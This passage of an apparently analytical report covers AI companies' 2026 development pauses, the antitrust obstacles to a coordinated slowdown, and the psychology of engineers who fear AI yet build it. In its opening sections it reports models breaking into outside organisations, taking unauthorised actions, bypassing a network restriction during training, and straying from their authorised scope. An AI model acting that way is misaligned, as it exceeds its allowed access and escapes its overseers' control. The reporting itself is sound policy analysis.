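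Anthropic found that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests. On 31 August it said it had halted outside tests of hacking and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. About 150 product engineers moved to security and related work, and product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual work. Axios observed that Anthropic and another company were pausing some training and releases but "neither is stopping".

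Amodei published his call for pacing on 12 September, and his main rivals answered within hours. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that Musk posted "Dario is right". Hassabis also supported the direction. Altman promised to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators, but none of the three specified how much slower anyone would go. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later.

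On 20 September an OpenAI agent bypassed a network restriction during training and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

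The next day President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, the companies should have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company could follow it fully without slowing its AI development.

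Of these cases, Anthropic's latest delay comes closest to deliberate pacing. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would put off pretraining its next generation of models, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and that some launches had been delayed. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard of safety. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) adds that Anthropic could extend the delay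 if the work had not gone well enough by January.

Staff were using the time mainly for security and alignment. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to this work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders of its capabilities teams. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it was also building highly restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. In effect, Anthropic was refusing to train a model until its safeguards met a standard, which is close to the pledge it had dropped in February. But in November it chose the standard itself and could change its mind.

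### How much stopped, and who could tell

The word "pause" covers quite different things in these cases.

| Company and time | What stopped | What went on | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | General release of its Mythos model | Development and other sales | About four months |
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, including its largest planned run | Other work, including Astra's release preparations | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
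| Anthropic, summer | Outside hacking tests, riskier training environments, some product features | Other training and releases | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, from September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Sales and, apparently, work on lesser models | No published end date |
| OpenAI, October | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of earlier models | Open-ended |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of the next generation, general release of some models | Current products and smaller-scale research | At least six weeks |

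Holding back a finished model protects the public from misuse, but it does not necessarily slow development, because engineers can still use the model inside the company. Delaying pretraining comes closer to what people who fear superintelligence want, but researchers can still use the time to prepare a better training run. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) cites notes in which Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

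The companies are the main source for all these dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the November delay happened, since no outsider saw the original schedule or will see the training begin. The blogger still believes that Anthropic moved something in its schedule. Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus of 26 October that it was delaying a new model "for more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

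No outside body has publicly verified when any of the pauses in the table began or ended. METR had people inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, which might have provided a better check, but the report it published in November was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR also investigated the Hugging Face attack, but that investigation did not confirm that OpenAI's training had stopped.

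### Did rivals gain from the pauses?

Amodei estimated that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos, Tech Trenches reports. But it did not lose the lead altogether. Anthropic later released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against dangerous requests. According to The Next Web, Fable 5 topped every major benchmark and briefly made Anthropic the clear leader in publicly available AI. Reuters, citing a source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

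OpenAI's August pause had no visible effect on its competitive position. The company released GPT-6 Astra two days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, and on 7 September the two models tied for first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 53 points.

By the end of September Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was ahead. OpenAI's second pause doesn't explain that lead, because Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to the pause, and the model must have been finished by then. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably did hurt OpenAI, since it lost the release it had planned for October. OpenAI says that it paused "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. Its sales seem to have held up. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September, compared with more than $40 billion in another report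 in August.

It is too early to tell whether rivals will gain from Anthropic's November delay, because the model it affects will not appear before 2027. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest American rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half that lead. Amodei puts Chinese models six to 12 months behind American ones, so the same delay would use up 12 to 23 per cent of the lead over China. These figures assume that rivals keep their pace, and one seems to have done so. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

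Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for eleven days, rose on the morning the delay was announced, by about 7 per cent according to Tech Trenches and 8 per cent according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. The rise does not show what investors thought of the delay, because a major share index was adding the company that day, which forces some funds to buy.

Two leading companies each held something back and remained leaders, which contradicts the strongest version of the claim, that a company that slows down alone can no longer compete. Their cases are consistent with the weaker version, that a company that slows down loses part of its lead. Both companies say this happened to them.

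Little more can be concluded from these pauses, because they were short and partial, and most of what is known about them comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed parts of their work at about the same time in late summer, so neither had to hold back while its closest rival worked at full speed. Demand for AI was growing so fast that a company could lose customers to a rival and still report record sales. A company whose agents break into other people's computers may also face lawsuits and lose customers, so it might pause for a few weeks even if it cared only about money.

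By Amodei's figures, a company could pause for six weeks and still be in front, but a year's pause would put it behind all its American rivals and level with or behind the Chinese ones. This is why Anthropic and OpenAI both want shared rules. A company can evidently pause briefly on its own, but no frontier company's leader has tried a pause long enough to gain the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

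### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

OpenAI complained in November that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. Rivals could remove this uncertainty by sharing their plans and agreeing on limits, but that might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company is free to delay its next model on its own, but if four companies agree to delay theirs, their customers lose the benefit of competition, much as they would if the companies agreed to raise prices.

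A good motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding by its members because it thought low bids would lead to dangerous construction. The court held that competitors cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that say competition makes them cut corners come close to making the same argument. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, consulted antitrust experts for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One of them cited the case and doubted that agencies or courts may weigh harm to competition against gains in safety at all.

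Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful coordination was "legally challenging" and asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let competitors have certain conversations about safety. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. But Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). His policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

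Almost immediately, on 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company is now called, alleging that they had illegally agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) identifies paying subscribers as those who may have been harmed. The plaintiffs want three times their damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

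Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance. They even cite Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the conduct was legally risky. But they do not claim that the companies' fears are fake.

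The case looks weak in one respect, because the leaders endorsed slowing down but never publicly agreed on a speed, a date or a product to delay. It could still discourage them from agreeing on anything more definite. When an executive says he will slow down if his rivals do, his offer could lead to cooperation in a stag hunt, but a plaintiff's lawyer could present it to a jury as one side of a conspiracy.

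American officials have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption but open to some cooperation. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the present leaders from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, offered a meeting to any frontier company with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis that reports both remarks, says that AI companies could probably share warnings about model vulnerabilities and attempted misuse. In a 2014 policy statement, the two agencies reassured companies that they could share technical warnings about cyberattacks, and the same reasoning would probably apply. A pacing agreement would require talks about when to release models, how much to spend on training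 and how fast to innovate, which are legally far riskier.

The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance, through a business review letter, whether it intends to challenge a plan. It relaunched this service in July 2026. Lent and Schwartz (2026) point out in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* that the department withdrew a letter from 1987 in August, so companies cannot be sure how long such a letter will protect them. Agency guidance also describes only what the agency itself will do. A court may find it persuasive, but it would not prevent another private lawsuit like the one in September.

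An exemption has little support outside the government either. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey, published on 17 November, opposed one but thought guidance would help. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request a ruse. The EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and its antitrust chief has argued that competition between AI companies reduces the risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. As of early December, neither Congress nor any agency appears to have granted the companies a waiver.

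Antitrust law therefore explains quite well why the companies have not agreed on a common speed limit, but not why any one of them keeps going, because each is free to slow down by itself. The companies can also ask for legislation together, since American courts generally protect joint lobbying. If Congress set a speed limit, companies would be obeying the law instead of making a pact, and most of the antitrust problem would disappear.

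### What the law required by December 2026

Congress had not passed such a law by early December. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, said that eleven weeks had passed since Amodei's first essay with "no new laws, no real enforcement". Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, describes states acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

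The US states that have acted mostly require transparency. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. None of these laws limits how fast a company may improve its models.

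The Trump administration has put more effort into restraining the states than into restraining AI companies. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the administration's main attempts to override those laws has taken the form of a statute.

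A Republican and a Democrat introduced the most prominent federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would cover developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. The original version would have stopped states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor, published an outline on 19 November that would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but she had not yet released the full text. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the bill will lapse and the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

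## What can psychology explain about holding both beliefs?

Antitrust law may keep companies from agreeing to slow down, but it doesn't keep engineers who fear AI from quitting. A few have quit publicly, while others say they share the fear but stay. Psychological research suggests several ways people might cope with staying despite their fear, and in some of them, believing that AI cannot be stopped would help a great deal.

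A belief with a psychological cause can still be true. An engineer's main reason for believing that China will build superintelligence may be that the belief comforts him, but China may still build it. Motives matter more where the evidence is thin, because people who need a conclusion tend to accept weak arguments for it. Motives are therefore a better reason to distrust confident claims about which agreements Beijing would refuse to sign than to distrust the claim that one company cannot stop the whole industry.

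### What studies of AI staff have found

Hardly anyone has studied the psychology of AI developers directly. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), a dissertation, asked machine-learning researchers about ethics and responsibility, but it reports nothing of their answers except that some researchers accept responsibility and others defer it.

Surveys mostly record what researchers believe, not why they believe it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77 per cent of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 42 per cent agreed that AI with human-level generality is too far away to be worth worrying about, so at least 19 per cent agreed with both statements. Responses to the second statement correlated strongly with the experts' other beliefs about AI. This could be because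 researchers reason from one belief to the next, or because they pick up a set of views from their colleagues.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) addressed the question more directly in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at frontier companies and four who had left one. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Everyone at a frontier company reported regular discussions about AI improving itself, and some said their leaders encouraged these discussions. One participant said that anyone who raised such ideas in a university risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot".

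Company staff therefore don't seem to have to hide their fear from each other. They may also have been unusual before they were hired, since participants said that "deep believers" often move from universities to the companies. Staff have also seen sceptics proved wrong. One participant said that objections raised two and four years earlier "just turned out to be false". This record is a good reason to expect rapid progress, but it has little bearing on whether governments could halt it.

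Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom declined or did not answer, and found ten of their 25 participants through recommendations and professional contacts. They did not test any psychological mechanism. Applying the mechanisms below to AI developers requires extrapolating from experiments on other people, many of them students, who faced much smaller problems.

### Accepting what seems certain

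People tend to like things more when they think they will happen anyway. Before the American presidential election of 2000, the psychologists Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost gave 288 adults different accounts of how likely George W. Bush and Al Gore were to win. Democrats and Republicans both found a candidate more desirable when his victory seemed more likely, even if he belonged to the other party, but people without a party did not. In a second study, 203 students similarly found a possible change in their tuition fees more desirable when it seemed more likely. The researchers called this rationalisation, meaning that people change how they see something to make it more acceptable.

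But people also resist restrictions and want a forbidden thing more, which psychologists call reactance. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) proposed that whether people resist a restriction or come to accept it depends on how certain it is. They told 76 students that lower speed limits in cities would make people safer. Some also read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and others that it would do so if a majority of officials voted for it, which was likely. Compared with students who read about no such plan, those who read that the change was definite liked lower limits more. Those who read that it was only likely liked them less, although this difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Both effects came from students who drove often.

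In the second experiment, 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving. People who thought the ban would definitely come into force in the United States said that using a phone in the car mattered less to them. Those who read that there was a small chance officials would reject the ban said it mattered more. Neither effect appeared when the ban was in India. Laurin explained in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They’re Stuck With* that if she can do nothing about a restriction, "I'm better off if I just give up", but a chance of beating it makes it worth wanting the forbidden thing enough to fight for it.

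These studies were small. The second had eight groups of about 32 people. Laurin and her co-authors also expected that people would refuse to rationalise some things, such as a law under which the state arranged all marriages, even when the outcome was certain. *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) later found a more complicated pattern, in which people accepted a restrictive policy when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but they had little mental capacity to spare.

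Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, then studied real events. San Franciscans viewed a ban on selling plastic water bottles more favourably just after it took effect than others had just before. Smokers in Ontario, surveyed again after the province banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, said they had done less of their smoking in those places than they had originally reported. Americans viewed Donald Trump's presidency more favourably in the three days after his first inauguration than before it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, even people who had wanted someone else to win, or who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony, tended to become more favourable. The size of the shift varies with the person and the issue. American support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe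 v. Wade*, but attitudes to same-sex marriage moved less after the Supreme Court legalised it, according to the Association's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*

If these results carry over to AI, people who are sure that superintelligence is coming should like the idea more and fear it less. Sutton, who wants humanity to prepare for its succession without fear, fits this prediction well, but Amodei, Altman and Hubinger are still afraid. Some of them may describe the benefits of AI so warmly because they are rationalising, or simply because they expect the benefits to be large.

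Another problem with using these experiments to explain the inevitability claim is the direction of cause. The researchers changed how certain an event seemed and measured how much people liked it. Critics of the AI companies usually allege the reverse, that people decide AI is inevitable because they are already building it.

### Building something one fears

The critics' version is closer to the theory of cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger published in 1957. He proposed that people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions, and that they change something to reduce the discomfort. Often they change a belief, since they can't undo what they have done. Cushman (2019), in *Rationalization is rational*, describes this as a process in which people act, make up the beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible, and then often adopt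 them.

In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and James Carlsmith made male students at Stanford do dull tasks for an hour and paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next student that the tasks were fun. On a scale from −5 to +5, the students who received $1 later rated the tasks at 1.35 on average. Those who received $20 rated them at −0.05, and students who had told no lie rated them at −0.45. Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that $20 was a good enough excuse for lying, but that students paid $1 had no such excuse and so persuaded themselves that they had more or less told the truth.

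Support for the theory has since weakened. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues reported a test by 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants, in which students wrote essays in favour of something they opposed. According to the theory, students who felt free to refuse should have changed their minds more than those who did not, but there was no significant difference. Students who argued against their own view did change their minds more than students who wrote on a neutral topic. So people's opinions may well drift towards what they say and do, but psychologists are now less sure that discomfort over a free choice is the reason.

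Of the mechanisms in this section, dissonance most directly explains why somebody would hold both beliefs. An engineer who believes that AI could kill everyone, and who helps to build it, can escape the conflict between his belief and his work by resigning or by deciding that the danger is small. He can also decide that somebody will build it anyway, which lets him keep his job while still fearing AI.

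It is harder to show that this happened to any particular person. Altman feared superhuman AI and expected someone to develop it before he had an AI company, so neither belief can have begun as an excuse for running OpenAI. He claimed that stopping was almost certainly impossible in the same months that he was planning a new lab, so that claim could more easily have been an excuse. Amodei was still running Anthropic when he gave up his view that slowing down was untenable, although keeping it would have been more comfortable. Two months later his company delayed its next model. Dissonance theory predicts that his belief and conduct would change together, but the same would happen if he had honestly changed his mind.

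If a large reward is a good enough excuse, as the experiment with $1 and $20 suggests, the best-paid engineers should have the least need to believe in inevitability, because they can tell themselves that they do the work for the money. But that excuse works only for people who don't mind thinking of themselves that way, and someone who joined a company to make AI safe would still need a better reason.

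### Leaving the responsibility to others

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people avoid feeling guilty when they act against their own standards. They may give a harmful act a milder name, compare it with something worse, play down its effects, or place the responsibility on an authority or a group.

In a 2005 study, Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo questioned prison staff in three southern American states. Members of the teams that carried out executions justified the death penalty more strongly and took less personal responsibility than guards who had no part in executions. The staff who comforted the families disengaged least. This fits Bandura's theory, but the researchers compared different people rather than following the same people over time. Staff who already approved of executions may have been more willing to join those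 teams.

People can also feel less responsible when they share responsibility with a group. In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students in New York overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85 per cent went for help before it ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who believed four others were listening. In 2011, Peter Fischer and colleagues combined many such studies, with more than 7,700 participants in total, and found that people helped less when others were present, but that the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies.

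Thousands of people contribute to frontier AI, and anyone who wants to can easily leave the responsibility to others. An engineer can point to the company's leaders, who can point to their rivals. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted Treasury Secretary Bessent as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". Coxon criticised this habit in an interview with Axios, saying that the industry is sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, which people can use to justify pushing ahead, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

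People who point to what others are doing may be right, since rivals exist and no engineer controls what China does. Bandura's theory is more useful for noticing what people leave out, such as what their own company could do alone. It also predicts that they will play down the harm, but the evidence for this is mixed. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately", as quoted in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. Hubinger's public statements, however, are hard to explain as an attempt to avoid guilt by minimising the danger. He put the chance of extinction above 10 per cent and added that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher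 quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

### Fear with nothing to do about it

Public health campaigns often try to frighten people into changing their behaviour. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain when this works. According to the model, people first judge how serious a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If they are frightened enough, they then consider whether anything would help and whether they could do it. If they think there is something they can do that would help, they try to control the danger. Otherwise they try to control their fear, for example by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or getting angry with whoever warned them.

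Later reviews support part of this. In 2000, Witte and Mike Allen concluded that frightening messages changed behaviour most when they also convinced people that they could do something effective, and produced the most defensive reactions when they did not. In 2013, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues reviewed the few experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to respond, and measured what people did. The threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to respond. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from more than 27,000 people and found that frightening messages had a modest effect overall. Adding advice on how to respond made the effect larger, but they found no circumstances in which the messages backfired. The reviews therefore suggest that frightening messages work better when people have something they can do, but they differ on whether frightening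 people without it does any harm.

The inevitability claim is that nothing would help. If Witte is right, we should expect people who fear AI and accept that claim to stop thinking about the danger or keep busy with something else. Coxon seems to have had such people in mind when he asked researchers whether they should put their heads down and tell themselves that it is happening anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces this part of his thread in Turkish.

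The model may also help explain why so many employees signed "Pacing the Frontier". The petition gave them a way to act that carried little personal risk and did not depend on their own company going first. *We Should Slow Down*, an essay by someone who regretted missing the petition, supports slowing down but identifies no way to do it "except government". People who think this way can support a response, but someone else has to carry it out.

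Most of the research concerns dangers that individuals can do something about, like smoking or driving without a seat belt. A smoker can protect himself by quitting, but an engineer who leaves an AI company is in as much danger as before. Fear may well move AI developers to act less often than it moves smokers.

### "Technically sweet"

Some people build frightening things because the work is fascinating. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the Second World War, described this in 1954 at a hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", he said, adding that people argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He said this was how it had been with the atomic bomb.

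The remark also helps to explain why Oppenheimer stopped opposing the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 he chaired a committee of scientists that advised against rushing to build one, partly on moral grounds and partly because nobody had a workable design. President Truman ordered the work anyway. In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked workable, and Oppenheimer dropped his objections, although the design had resolved only the technical doubts and not the moral ones. But Truman had already overruled him, and Oppenheimer gave his explanation years later to people who were questioning his loyalty, so it may be incomplete.

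Hinton used to quote the remark when people asked how he could work on a technology that might be dangerous. In 2015 he told a *New Yorker* reporter that he could give the usual arguments, but that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". That answer was more candid than the one he gave in 2023, when he consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done the work. It also does not depend on AI being inevitable, because someone who is drawn to a problem will work on it whether or not others would solve it.

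Advanced AI has more to attract people in 2026 than it did before. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Mills also reports that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers at both companies. *We Should Slow Down* shows how someone can feel this attraction and the fear at once. The writer fears that rapid change will strain a fragile society. But the writer also dreamed of AI agents nearly nine years ago, is "tremendously excited" about what small companies will do with freely available models, and calls this an amazing time to be alive.

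Curiosity better explains why people start and enjoy working on AI than why they think nobody can stop its development. It could contribute to that belief indirectly, because people who find a problem irresistible may assume that everyone else does too.

### Who leaves and who stays

Frontier companies could be full of people who hold both beliefs even if none of them deceived themselves. Suppose 1,000 qualified people fear AI. Half of them think it can be stopped, and the other half think it can't. If 10 per cent of the first half and 40 per cent of the second take jobs at frontier companies, the companies will employ 50 people who think AI can be stopped and 200 who think it can't. Four-fifths of their frightened staff would then hold both beliefs, although nobody had changed their mind. The share would rise further if the people who resigned were mostly those who think AI can be stopped.

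Coxon is one of those. In his thread, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the risks, while those at Anthropic thought they had to build superintelligence themselves because nobody else would act responsibly. He replied that people should join such a race only if they are extraordinarily confident that no better path exists. He was optimistic about coordination and thought that warnings such as the attack on Hugging Face had made it more feasible for American companies to agree on a pace. Preventing a global race might require sacrifices, he wrote, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

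Coxon and Hubinger largely agree about the danger. Stanciuc suggests that they differ over whether the competitive argument is a good enough reason to keep working. If so, their case looks more like a disagreement about strategy than self-deception by one of them. Hubinger also believes that Anthropic "is trying its best", so his reasons for staying don't depend only on the belief that AI development can't be stopped.

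Others stay even though they want the work to stop. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and an OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

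Mills's sources were unnamed and are unlikely to be typical, since contented employees have less reason to talk to a reporter. She does not say how many of them wanted training to stop, and some worked outside the two companies. But their accounts are evidence against the idea that everyone who stays has accepted the work. A person can stay in the hope of changing the company from within, and some do have influence. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a small group of highly sought-after researchers who challenge their executives and shape company policy.

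Laurin's experiments suggest that people will object more once they see a chance of success. That could be why more staff spoke out after the summer of 2026, when the heads of several companies said they wanted to slow down. But the attack on Hugging Face had also given them more to fear, and some had spoken out much earlier. In February, when Amodei still called slowing down untenable, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported public warnings and resignations at several companies.

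### Comfortable beliefs among the critics

Critics of the companies also have comfortable beliefs. Some academics interviewed by Field and colleagues described scepticism as part of their culture. One professor said, "If you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". Another participant thought academics avoided talking about human-level AI for fear of losing funding. A professor who has spent twenty years on other methods may find it reassuring to believe that the current ones will soon stop improving, just as an engineer may take comfort in believing that nobody could have stopped their development.

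The belief that governments could easily control AI can be comforting too. In 2008 Kay and colleagues reported that people who had been thinking about events beyond their control put more faith in a God or a government that keeps order. A larger study in the Netherlands and the United States failed to reproduce the result for belief in God, so the evidence is weak. Still, someone terrified of superintelligence has a reason to want a treaty to work, and might scrutinize the problem of verifying one less.

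Believing that catastrophe is nearly certain can be comforting because it spares people from weighing the benefits of AI against a moderate risk or choosing between imperfect policies. People may also believe in a cause more strongly after giving something up for it. In a 1959 study, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills had some female students read embarrassing material aloud before they could join a discussion group. These students then rated a very dull discussion more highly than students who had joined easily did.

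By that logic, Coxon's resignation should have made him surer that he was right to leave. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, according to The Free Press Journal. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that he told the BBC soon afterwards that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future". But he also said that he had never personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, which someone who needs to justify leaving would have reason not to admit.

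## Do the companies gain from saying both things?

Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares had vested, but many people who warn about AI from inside the industry own a lot of shares. Sceptics suspect that these people profit from both the fear of AI and the claim that nobody can stop it.

The suspicion is reasonable. A company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is very powerful, which investors like to hear. If AI is coming whatever anyone does, opposing it is a waste of effort, and a worried government may as well work with the company that sounds most responsible. If AI is dangerous, it also needs rules, which a huge company can afford to follow more easily than a start-up. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a start-up with annual revenue of $100 million would spend half its revenue on it. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third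 quarter of 2026 alone, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*, and at that rate would spend less than a tenth of one per cent. On this account, the same people can be expected to express both beliefs, because the two together help sell AI more than either would alone.

### What the critics allege

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for critical writing that is "parasitic upon and even inflates hype" (quoted in Belshaw, *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*). He meant commentators who accept a salesman's claim that a technology will transform society but call the change bad instead of good. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* stretched the term to cover people who predict doom because they have something to sell. Vinsel's original meaning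 helps explain how opponents can spread a company's claims for it, since anyone who campaigns against superintelligence also tells the public that the companies may be about to build it.

A 2023 *Nature* editorial argued that talk of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build one, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, said in the editorial that open letters from technology leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". The editorial's point about competition has held up well, but its argument about regulation looks weaker now that some members of Congress want to ban superintelligence.

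Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, thinks Amodei is sincere. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he was not worried enough to delay selling shares. He thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. If they earn as much as Anthropic's engineers, the money will come from Anthropic's investors, and if they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He adds that supervisors inside banks have power only because the law puts them there. Amodei partly met this objection in November, when he asked Congress to make embedded evaluators compulsory.

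David Sacks, a technology investor who used to be President Trump's AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan account, collects his remarks. In October 2025 he accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". After Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026, he wrote that the capture "could not be more obvious" and that Anthropic's lobbyists were working against Amodei's high-minded words, but he gave no example there of what they had asked for. In May 2025 Sacks had called it legitimate to worry about a superintelligence beyond human control, though he objected that people were hyping the worry far beyond the evidence.

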